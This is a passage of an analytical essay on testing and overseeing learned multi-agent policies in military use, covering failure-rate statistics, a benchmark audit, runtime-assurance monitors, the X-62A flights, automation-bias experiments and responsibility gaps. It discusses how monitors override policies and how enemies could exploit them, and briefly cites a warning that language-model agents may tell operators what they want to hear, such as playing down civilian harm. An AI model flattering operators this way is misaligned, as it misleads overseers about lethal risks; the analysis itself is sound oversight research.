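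Most of the evidence therefore has to come from trials, which must cover far more combinations for a team than for one agent. Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In one part of their study, Gross and colleagues count a run as failed if its total reward is more than two standard deviations below the policy's own average. A team that averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 10 then fails below 80, while a team that averages 40 with the same spread fails only below 20, so the worse team could easily have the lower failure rate. This definition is adequate for comparing ways of searching for failures in one team, but a ministry should define failure by the events it wants to prevent, such as a collision, which Gross and colleagues' method allows.

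### How many trials are enough

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. The table gives the number of clean trials needed for stricter bounds and the time they would take at three live flights a day.

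| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at three flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 274 years |

Testing is faster in simulation. The Army's StarCraft II set-up ran 12,800 battles a day, so 300,000 would take a little over three weeks, but the resulting bound would apply only to battles in StarCraft II.

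A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. But the engineers will then presumably want to fix whatever went wrong, and the changed policy will not have flown any trials.

Live trials of learned policies have fallen far short of these numbers. Saab's Gripen E had flown three times with the Centaur agent when the company announced the project's results. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) quotes Helsing's Antoine Bordes as estimating that the agent had also gathered the equivalent of about 50 pilot years in a few hours of simulation. Three clean flights rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent. (This is the exact figure, because the $3/n$ shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials.) The simulated years may well be good reason to expect a lower failure rate, but that confidence comes from the simulator.

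The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the tests. If condition $c$ comes up with frequency $w_c$ and the policy fails in it with probability $f_c$, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_c w_c f_c$$

Testing bounds this sum only for the frequencies the testers chose. An enemy who learns where the policy is weak will change those frequencies, and if the enemy can bring about the worst condition at will, the failure rate becomes the largest $f_c$. A careful ministry would therefore want a separate bound for each condition. Four kinds of terrain, three states of the radio link and five enemy tactics make 60 conditions, so running 300 trials in each takes 18,000 trials. Being 95 per cent sure of all 60 bounds at once takes about 700 trials in each, or roughly 42,000, and these still wouldn't cover any tactic that nobody had thought of.

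Searching for failures, as Gross and colleagues and the Go researchers do, partly addresses this, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the searcher deliberately picks unusual cases. A search may also find no failures because it was poorly done.

### Ten copies of one policy

If one drone in a swarm of ten fails, the other nine can carry on, but this redundancy helps only when drones fail for separate reasons. Even if each drone fails on just 1 per cent of missions, the risk to the group depends on whether they fail together. A cracked rotor affects one drone, but if the policy mistakes snow-covered ground for open water, every drone that carries it will make the same mistake in the same conditions.

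| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which at least one drone fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Missions on which all ten fail | $10^{-18}$% | 1% |
| Drone failures per 100 missions, on average | 10 | 10 |

Both columns have the same average number of failures, so a report that gave only the average would hide the difference. The group with the shared flaw even looks more reliable most of the time, because no drones fail on 99 missions out of 100. Even if the flaw causes only one failure in ten and the rest are independent, all ten drones fail together on about one mission in 1,000.

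Testing also provides less evidence when the drones share flaws. If ten drones fly 30 missions and the danger comes from something they all meet together, such as the weather or a jammer, the missions count as 30 trials rather than 300. A record with no failures then supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

An army could put different policies on different drones, which should make a chance flaw from one training run less likely to affect them all. But the attack on KataGo also beat other developers' Go programs, so policies developed separately can still share weaknesses. Mixing policies also brings back the problem of mismatched conventions. A different kind of backup, such as a few hand-written rules for returning to base, probably shares fewer flaws with the policy than a second network would.

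### What a benchmark score contains

Buyers rarely see trial records and are usually shown only scores. Rice and colleagues' November 2026 audit examines how informative the scores from CAGE Challenge 4 are. This widely used challenge is the standard test for MARL in cyber defence. Five learned defenders, the "blue agents", protect a simulated computer network against a scripted attacker. The test imitates a security team protecting an organisation's computers, which is very different from battlefield planning, but any military simulator would produce scores in a similar way.

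The team loses points when the attacker disrupts users' work or services. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593. The two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have published scores of −193.68 and −129.53. Rice and colleagues reproduced both scores closely, but there is a problem with what goes into them.

One of the defenders' actions, Restore, wipes a computer and reinstalls it. The team loses a point for each Restore, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. The penalty is sensible because the computer is out of use during the reinstall. But a Restore takes five time steps, and the simulator silently discards any other order the agent receives during that time. If the discarded order was a Restore, the team still loses a point.

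Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before giving it an order. Rice and colleagues switched this check off and also tried a more aggressive attacker. Each score below is an average over the same 100 simulated episodes.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Points charged for Restores in that test | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Check for busy agents switched off | −286.90 | −282.41 |
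| More aggressive attacker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

With the check off, H-MARL lost more than twice as many points, but the agents carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. Every computer also had the same history in both versions. The 146 extra points lost were penalties for orders that never ran.

The difference in Restore penalties also accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points by which H-MARL leads the other defender. A buyer who treated the whole lead as a measure of how well each defender keeps attackers out would therefore overestimate H-MARL's advantage.

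Test scores also depend on chance. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not those that the policy uses to pick its actions. For KEEP, the random choice of actions accounts for 88.9 per cent of the variation between episodes in the standard test. Its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard. If those two entries vary as much as KEEP does, their order could be due to chance. When KEEP's own version of the script runs in parallel with 12 processes, 100 test episodes contain at most 12 different scenarios. If a flaw depends only on the scenario, 100 clean runs would then support an upper bound of 22 per cent on how often it occurs, instead of 3 per cent. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that came from this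 parallel mode.

The last row of the table matters most for military use. The new attacker has the same actions as the old one, but it moves faster towards full control of a computer, returns more often to computers it already holds and spends more time doing damage. Rice and colleagues set its probabilities by hand, without searching for the defenders' weaknesses, and losses still rose about sixfold.

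The researchers also initially mistook discarded orders for evidence that H-MARL was harder to direct than KEEP. They had built the test to study a supervisor, a simple program that orders a Restore whenever it knows a computer is compromised. Under the aggressive attacker, the supervisor recovered 49 per cent of KEEP's added losses but only 14 per cent of H-MARL's. H-MARL's agents were busy more often, and the simulator had discarded most of the supervisor's orders. When the supervisor waited for agents to be free, it recovered 67 per cent of KEEP's added losses and 59 per cent of H-MARL's. Anyone who tests human override in a simulator could make the same mistake unless the simulator records both the orders given and the orders carried out.

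Rice and colleagues propose reporting four facts with every score: which trained version produced it, how the testers sampled the runs and how much the results varied, what they counted and in which scenario, and which attacker the defenders faced. Each of the five published tables they checked lacked at least one of these facts. A ministry could require all four in its contracts. The audit covers only one simulator and two learned defenders, so it can't show how common such faults are elsewhere. But finding them took access to the source code and a record of every step, which buyers of military software often don't have.

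### Runtime assurance, step by step

If testing cannot show that a network is safe, engineers can use *runtime assurance*, in which a simpler, separate monitor checks the learned policy while it runs and overrides it when it is about to leave a safe region. For example, two drones might be flying straight at each other at 20 metres a second each. They must stay at least 50 metres apart, and the backup manoeuvre is for both to brake to a hover.

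The gap closes at 40 metres a second. Suppose the brakes take half a second to respond, which uses up 20 metres, and that each drone then needs 40 metres to stop. The manoeuvre has to begin while the gap is at least

$$50 + 20 + 40 + 40 = 150 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor repeats the following steps ten times a second:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as continuing straight ahead.
2. The monitor calculates the smallest gap that could result by the next check. At these speeds it is 4 metres less than now.
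3. If that gap would still be at least 150 metres, the action goes through.
4. If not, the monitor discards the action and both drones brake.
5. When the drones have a clear way past each other, the policy gets control back.

At a gap of 156 metres, the drones fly on because the next gap would be 152 metres, which still leaves room to brake. At 152 metres, the next gap would be 148, which is too small, so they brake at once and stop 52 metres apart. Because the monitor only allows actions that leave room to brake, drones that start with enough room will always have enough, whatever the network proposes. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the brakes and the position data, but they can treat the network as a black box.

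*Shielding* is a closely related method that usually acts earlier, removing unsafe actions before the policy chooses. At 152 metres, the shield would remove "continue" and might leave both "brake" and "turn away", so the policy could pick whichever served the mission better. The shield has to check every available action, which is quick for a list of ten orders but much harder for a control stick that can take any position.

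Both methods work only if their assumptions hold. If the second drone belongs to another supplier and doesn't brake, it will fly into the 50-metre zone however early the first one stops. If each reported position may be 10 metres out, the threshold has to rise by 20 metres. A faked position signal could give the policy and the monitor false positions at the same time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a study of hazards in flight tests of neural networks, includes such common-cause scenarios, in which one fault affects several parts of a system. The design it analyses combines collision avoidance, a geofence and a monitor of the aircraft's flight limits, with a safety pilot as backup.

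In war, a safeguard that relies on a backup manoeuvre also works only if that manoeuvre is safe. Hovering is safe over a test range but makes a drone an easy target over an enemy position. An enemy who worked out what triggers the manoeuvre could fly cheap drones at expensive ones to make them stop.

A monitor also does not assess whether a plan is good. When vehicle B drove into the ambush at the ford because its radio was silent, it kept its distance from the other vehicles and stayed inside the permitted area, so a monitor that checked separation and boundaries would not have stopped it. Designers can add more limits, such as a minimum fuel reserve or a line that no unit may cross without permission. To block every unwise crossing, however, the monitor would have to identify which crossings were unwise, and a program that could do this could also do the planning.

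### The X-62A flights

Runtime assurance with learned policies in a full-sized aircraft is best documented for the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA and the Air Force used it to move agents in the Air Combat Evolution programme from simulators to real flight. The flights were at the lowest tactical level, with one learned agent controlling one aircraft, so they did not test coordination among agents.

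Developers first loaded their AI software into the X-62A jet in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations. By September 2023 the X-62A was dogfighting against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first such test in the air. Kohler's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), lists 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI at any moment but never had to during the dogfights.

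The accounts differ slightly on when the 21 flights took place. The Defense Department's update, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), puts them all between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts them all before the dogfights began.

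The programme trained and tested the agents on staying within the aircraft's limits, avoiding collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and following rules on combat training, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire. The department wrote that it did this "in advance of formal verification methods", which means without a proof. Johns Hopkins APL built the training rules and safety protocols into the test software. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet as an example of a "knock-it-off" rule, which ends an engagement when an aircraft breaks it. A monitor can enforce this kind of rule. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team had to add one before the agents could fly a real jet.

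The agents were backed up by a safety system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the jet and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the team did not change this system when it installed the AI, and that every test counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. The flights are therefore strong evidence that a well-tried monitor, backed by a pilot, lets people fly unproven policies safely.

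The 21 flights are much weaker evidence about the policies. DARPA reported no violations of the training rules, and FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* takes this to mean that the AI flew as safely as a human pilot. Twenty-one flights are too few to establish that. Even if they had all tested one unchanged agent, the absence of violations would only rule out failure rates above 13 per cent per flight, with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers sometimes changed the agents overnight and flew them the next morning, so each version had far fewer than 21 trials. Air Force and Navy fighter pilots have had dozens of mid-air collisions over several decades, so a collision on any one flight is rare, and an agent would have to fly thousands of times to show that it matches that record. Officials have also kept the results of the dogfights secret, so the public record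 doesn't show how well the agents fought.

Testing has since widened. In April 2026, AI agents in the X-62A used data from a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Tests that month also tried out safety rules that stop autonomous vehicles from exceeding limits set by the user (Tinker Air Force Base, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). AI agents now also fly ordinary F-16s fitted with a switch that returns control to the pilot. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said in the agency's July announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI in real war (DARPA, 2026). The next phase will test several agents in flight together.

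### Testing again after every update

Nearly everything above assumes that the policy stays the same, but developers value being able to change it. Bordes called the ability to change and update Centaur's model one of the project's key successes. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the X-62A's safety trips allow a team to fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, without raising new airworthiness questions.

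The case for this speed is serious. If an enemy brings in a new jammer, a policy that has passed 300 trials against it may be worth more than one that has passed 300,000 against the old jammer. In Walsh and colleagues' example, tactical knowledge lasts a few weeks, so a 100-day test campaign would take too long. Delay also leads to deaths if the alternative is to send a crewed aircraft or go without the tool. And developers learn things from flying that they can't learn from simulation, as the differences found on the X-62A's first flights show.

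Retraining produces a new network, and trials of the old one apply to it only as far as the two behave alike, which nobody can check by inspecting the networks. For example, Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with the same repaired recipe, changing only the random starting point, and the three copies scored −190, −219 and −317. Two of them were still improving when training stopped, so some of that spread may be due to timing. Even so, a certificate issued for the first copy would have been badly wrong if applied to the third. An update that fixes one weakness can also create another, and if it goes to a whole fleet overnight, every drone gets the new flaw at the same time.

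An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2023) attributes the dispute partly to a difference in culture between software firms, which tolerate breakage, and flight testers, who don't. It calls testing every possible use and abuse of an AI "a virtually infinite task" and recommends what test pilots call *envelope expansion*, which means starting well inside the limits and gradually widening the tested range as results come in. The X-62A's testers did this by flying defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, then head-on passes.

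Even where rules such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 require testing, somebody has to decide how much of it to repeat after each change. For vehicles, the X-62A suggests a reasonable approach, in which the monitor and its limits stay fixed and any change to them requires a full round of tests. A change to the learned policy requires only a shorter round, so the policy can be updated quickly. The shorter round should repeat every situation that has caused a failure so far, add some that the developers haven't seen, and test the new version alongside the previous one if the two will fly together. If no pilot is aboard, the monitor also needs a backup manoeuvre that doesn't depend on one.

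This division is much less useful for software that recommends plans, because no fixed set of limits separates a good plan from a bad one. A staff could at least run the old and new versions on the same twenty past exercises and examine every case where the recommendations differ. That would take a few days of officers' time for each update, and if updates came every week, the staff would soon stop doing it.

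## Human judgement over learned plans

No monitor can recognise a good plan, so the last check on a recommended plan is the person who approves it. Armed forces usually describe this approval as control, because the software only proposes and a commander decides. But a person who approves a plan controls it only if four premises hold:

1. The person understands the plan well enough to judge it.
2. The person has time to do so.
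3. The person is free to refuse.
4. The person can still change what happens.

At the tactical level, a staff officer might have an hour before a battle to choose among three machine-made plans for a river crossing. During the battle, an operator might supervise 20 drones.

### The officer and the operator

An officer can read the routes and timings in each plan and check that the tanks have enough fuel, but can't see from the plan how the policy would respond if the enemy did something else. This matters less if soldiers carry out the written plan themselves. But if the same policy will direct the units, the officer has approved only one recorded run, and the real battle will differ from it.

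When one drone turns west, the operator may struggle to tell whether it is reacting to a vehicle that another drone detected, following a convention the team learned in training, or making a mistake. Practice with the system may help only up to a point. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) notes an apparent limit on how well people understand complicated robot policies, even after several kinds of teaching.

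Officers also have little time to judge each plan, partly because software produces so many. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes DASH-2, a 2025 experiment in which two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. An officer who spent a minute on each of one tool's roughly 300 solutions to a single problem would need five hours. The list therefore has to be shortened, and if software cuts it to three, the officer never sees the other 297 solutions.

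If each drone needs a decision every $T$ seconds and the operator takes $t$ seconds to make one, the operator can supervise at most

$$N = \frac{T}{t}$$

drones. With a request from each drone every two minutes and 15 seconds per decision, the limit is eight. An operator with 20 drones has six seconds per decision, and often less, because a jammer or an ambush affects many drones at once and their requests arrive together.

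The officer is formally free to reject all three plans. But if the staff has stopped writing its own plans, rejecting them means starting again with less than an hour left. Three plans from one policy, trained on one reward, may also be versions of the same idea. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software structures the choice before the human is involved.

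Habit can make people even less likely to reject an automated system's output. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of using the automated settings by default.

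The operator's control depends heavily on what the drones do when they get no answer. If they go ahead unless the operator objects, an overloaded operator consents to everything by failing to respond. If they wait for approval, they may hover within range of enemy guns, which pressures the operator to approve quickly.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, raises a related worry about targeting. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have left many targets alone partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people find 100 targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. Restraint that used to come from limited capacity would then depend on people repeatedly deciding not to attack. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies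 in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

The officer can usually revise a plan until the units move, and often afterwards, but the operator's orders may arrive too late or not at all. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 100 metres during a five-second delay, and a jammer can block the order. An order that does arrive can also disrupt the team, because the remaining drones may never have trained with a teammate called away. In the cyber-defence simulator that Rice and colleagues audited, busy agents never carried out the supervisor's orders.

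The officer can therefore meet all four premises, provided the headquarters protects the hour and the staff can still plan without the software. An operator who approves individual actions by 20 drones probably can't meet them. That operator's real control comes from decisions made before take-off, such as where the drones may fly, what they may attack and when they must return.

### Automation bias and its opposite

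*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on software more than its reliability justifies. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject software even when the evidence supports following it. Aversion can also be deadly. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

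The broadest experiment on the subject is Horowitz and Kahn's, which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing, but the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases.

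Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence that declines with knowledge.

But their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The result is therefore good evidence that reliance varies with background, but weaker evidence that relying on the adviser was a mistake.

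Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and analysed right and wrong advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the civilians 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of all these rounds, and in that half the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and skill in the practice rounds.

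Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. A commander would want officers to respond as the cadets did, at least if the advisers were labelled accurately.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right at first and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. They describe a filter that kept only rounds where the advice contradicted the first answer. However, 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, should produce about 1,560 rounds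 before filtering, and the analysis contains 1,592.

The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the experiment can't establish that. West Point selects its students, 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and the civilians answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT became widely known. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

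Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross built a more realistic system, a replica of an AI targeting system, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. Participants approved strikes more readily on information from a human intelligence officer than from the software. More detailed information removed this difference, and Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias.

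This finding counts against the common prediction that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people, and someone who does not properly check recommendations from either would show no bias towards software. Greater willingness to approve a strike also does not mean that the strike is justified. The Australian Army Research Centre also suggests, based on realistic simulations of moral decisions, that people sometimes ignore a support system's data.

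So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people defer to machines. The aircraft task, with its limit of seven or ten seconds, resembles the drone operator's job much more than the staff officer's, and none of these experiments asked people to judge a MARL plan. There is also reason to expect vigilance to fall as software gets better, leaving an officer who has seen 50 good plans in a row poorly prepared for a bad one. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

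### Plans that people would not have found

RL is attractive for command partly because it may find plans that people would miss, but Bunch and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to trust such unintuitive recommendations.

When a learned plan resembles what the staff would have written, experience is a good guide to its quality, but the plan mainly saves time. A surprising plan may be better than anything the staff would have found, or it may exploit an error in the simulator, such as a radio range that is too long. Either way, it will look wrong to an experienced officer. Officers therefore lose the best plans if they reject every surprising one, but accepting them all would mean they had stopped checking.

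Checking a plan can be easier than finding one. For example, Frazer-Nash's developers concluded from replays that Red's fighters were protecting a satellite ground station. A staff could test that explanation by removing the satellite from the simulation. If Red then did just as well with its fighters elsewhere, that would support the explanation.

The officer needs independent evidence to learn whether the plan would also work outside the simulator, such as a measured radio range or a test against an opposing team that hasn't seen the plan. A staff with an hour can check one or two of the most important assumptions, but the drone operator can't check any in six seconds.

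### Explanations, confidence labels and rival plans

A MARL policy normally outputs actions without reasons, so any explanation has to come from another program. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) describes one that uses simulated runs to list each agent's completed tasks in order, then merges the lists into a diagram. An arrow connects two tasks only if one must come before the other. If one drone searches the north bank, another searches the south bank, and both then inspect the bridge, an arrow leads from each search to the inspection, but none connects the two searches.

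The program also answers questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. It compares situations in which the agents completed the task with other situations, finds the smallest set of conditions that distinguishes them, and states those conditions in a sentence. The word "may" marks conditions whose order is uncertain. A typical answer would be that both banks must be clear before the drones inspect the bridge, and that a third drone may also need to be in position.

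In two user studies, people with these summaries and answers did better on questions about the agents' behaviour. The studies did not test whether people made better decisions about approving a plan. An officer could understand the order of tasks and still not know that the plan fails if the enemy has mined the bridge. To show future behaviour, Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating several runs and presenting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. If a policy fails in one run out of 50, the most frequent diagram will probably not show the failure.

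*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) measured actual decisions in a simpler task. In the study, 131 students each completed 200 missions on a screen. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles. Software gave them advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. In half of the missions, it also displayed its calculations, the conditions it had considered and their projected effects on both options. With this information, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

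Explanations can also make people too willing to accept advice. In two earlier experiments with similar tasks, the benefit came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In another, people with more information rejected less of the wrong advice. The students could also work out the correct answer to their task from the screen, but a battle plan has no such answer.

Half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. These labels made no overall difference. When the label showed lower confidence, students rejected more advice, both wrong and right. Showing uncertainty is even less useful if the software is confident when it is wrong, as KataGo was during the cyclic attack.

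Offering rival plans may be a better remedy, if the software shows where they differ. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent in a small grid world, then compared its old and new policies. Those who saw the policies in situations chosen to highlight their differences were significantly better at judging whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. Demonstrations in the same or a random situation were less useful.

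This suggests that the staff officer should run all three plans in the situations where their results differ most, such as when the northern ford is mined, instead of watching each one win easily. But the plans share a reward, and comparing them with each other won't show what it leaves out, so at least one competing plan should come from another source, such as a conventional optimiser or the staff's own draft. If the staff writes its draft before seeing the machine's plans, the officer also has an independent judgement to compare them with.

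### Agent Network

The Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June 2026, is meant to bring this kind of decision to headquarters around the world. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's AI office leads the project with the U.S. commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The network builds on technology from Palantir, which supplies the software behind the existing Maven targeting system, and from Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI agents. The department describes the network's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning from the operational level down to individual attacks.

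Agent Network's agents are almost certainly built on language models, since the department says the project draws on leading AI companies. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* also discusses them as language-model agents. Official statements do not describe them as MARL policies. The failure rates of StarCraft commanders, the clashing conventions of separately trained drones and the tests based on agents' value estimates therefore do not apply to Agent Network.

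According to the department, Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders "remain in charge of every decision". They choose among the options the agents present, but the agents have already selected which developments to report. If the agents miss a refugee column, the commander has nothing to reject. Researchers use the term *error of omission* when someone fails to act because the software gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues' experiment could not measure such errors, because participants never had to notice a missing warning.

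The four premises apply to Agent Network as much as to any MARL planner. So do the problems of too little time and of options that software has already filtered. The experiments on automation bias are also relevant, since participants knew their adviser only as "an AI algorithm". Language models add a problem of their own. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that these models may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down the expected harm to civilians.

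The department promises rigorous testing and oversight. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that tracking the performance of every agent across the department is a major challenge. Defense One also reported that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

### Comparison with real staffs

Human planners are also slow and make mistakes, so a learned plan should be compared with what a real staff would produce in the same time. The Air Force's DASH-3 experiment in September 2025 suggests that the staff may do worse. American, Canadian and British personnel and AI tools from six companies worked on the same hypothetical tactical problems, such as planning an air strike or protecting a disabled ship. According to the U.S. Air Force, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The best tool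 reached 97 per cent, and the machines took less than a minute.

That is a very large difference, but the conditions favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, explains that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, but the company behind the best tool first cleaned up the data and translated the text for its software. The 97 per cent is also the result for the best of six tools. Ohlund says none was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

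The DASH-2 results were less one-sided. The tools were about 400 times faster than people, but the Air Force rated them about equally accurate. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the plans were not viable. The errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, were subtle and hard for a reviewer to catch. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and the Air Force says that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The Air Force has not described the tools in either experiment as MARL policies, so these results support machine planning in general more than MARL.

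Better software also makes human review harder to justify. Suppose a reviewer catches two in three bad plans but rejects one in ten sound plans. These rates are invented, but the shares of sound plans come from DASH-3.

| Per 100 plans | Human plans, 48% sound | Best tool's plans, 97% sound |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans caught | 35 | 2 |
| Bad plans missed | 17 | 1 |
| Sound plans rejected | 5 | 10 |

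Reviewing the human plans is clearly worthwhile. With the tool's plans, the reviewer rejects about five sound plans for every bad one caught, so the review is worthwhile only if using a bad plan does at least five times as much harm as losing a sound one. That is probably true before a battle, because a bad plan can get people killed and the tool can supply another sound plan within a minute. During the battle, if the reviewer rejects a drone's sound decision to turn away, the drone may be lost and there may be no time for another decision.

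## Who is accountable when a learned policy causes harm

Even careful reviewers let some bad plans through, and during a battle there may be no time for a review. Some philosophers argue that if a learned policy then causes civilian deaths, there may be no person who can fairly bear responsibility. Such a harm is called a *responsibility gap*.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article of that title. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as described, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. Matthias argued that this division doesn't suit a machine that learns, because the manufacturer didn't write the rules it acts on and the operator can't predict its behavior. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse if it continues during use, because trial and error requires the machine to make mistakes.

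Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers can reply that they warned the army it might attack the wrong people. The officer who sent it did not choose that target and could not have predicted it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

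The core of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if that person had enough control over the act that caused it, and enough foresight of it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over what a learned policy does in a particular situation.
3. So when a learned policy causes harm, nobody is responsible.

An obvious objection is that users exercise control when they decide how to deploy a learned policy. An artillery officer can't steer a shell after firing it, but is still responsible for choosing the target and the moment. The users of a learned policy likewise choose where it may fly, for how long and with what weapons. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that merely miss, but thinks it becomes less fair to blame the officer as the machine makes more of the choices. That seems right if the policy attacks a target nobody had reason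 to expect, but is much less convincing if the officer sent it to hunt vehicles on a road that civilians use.

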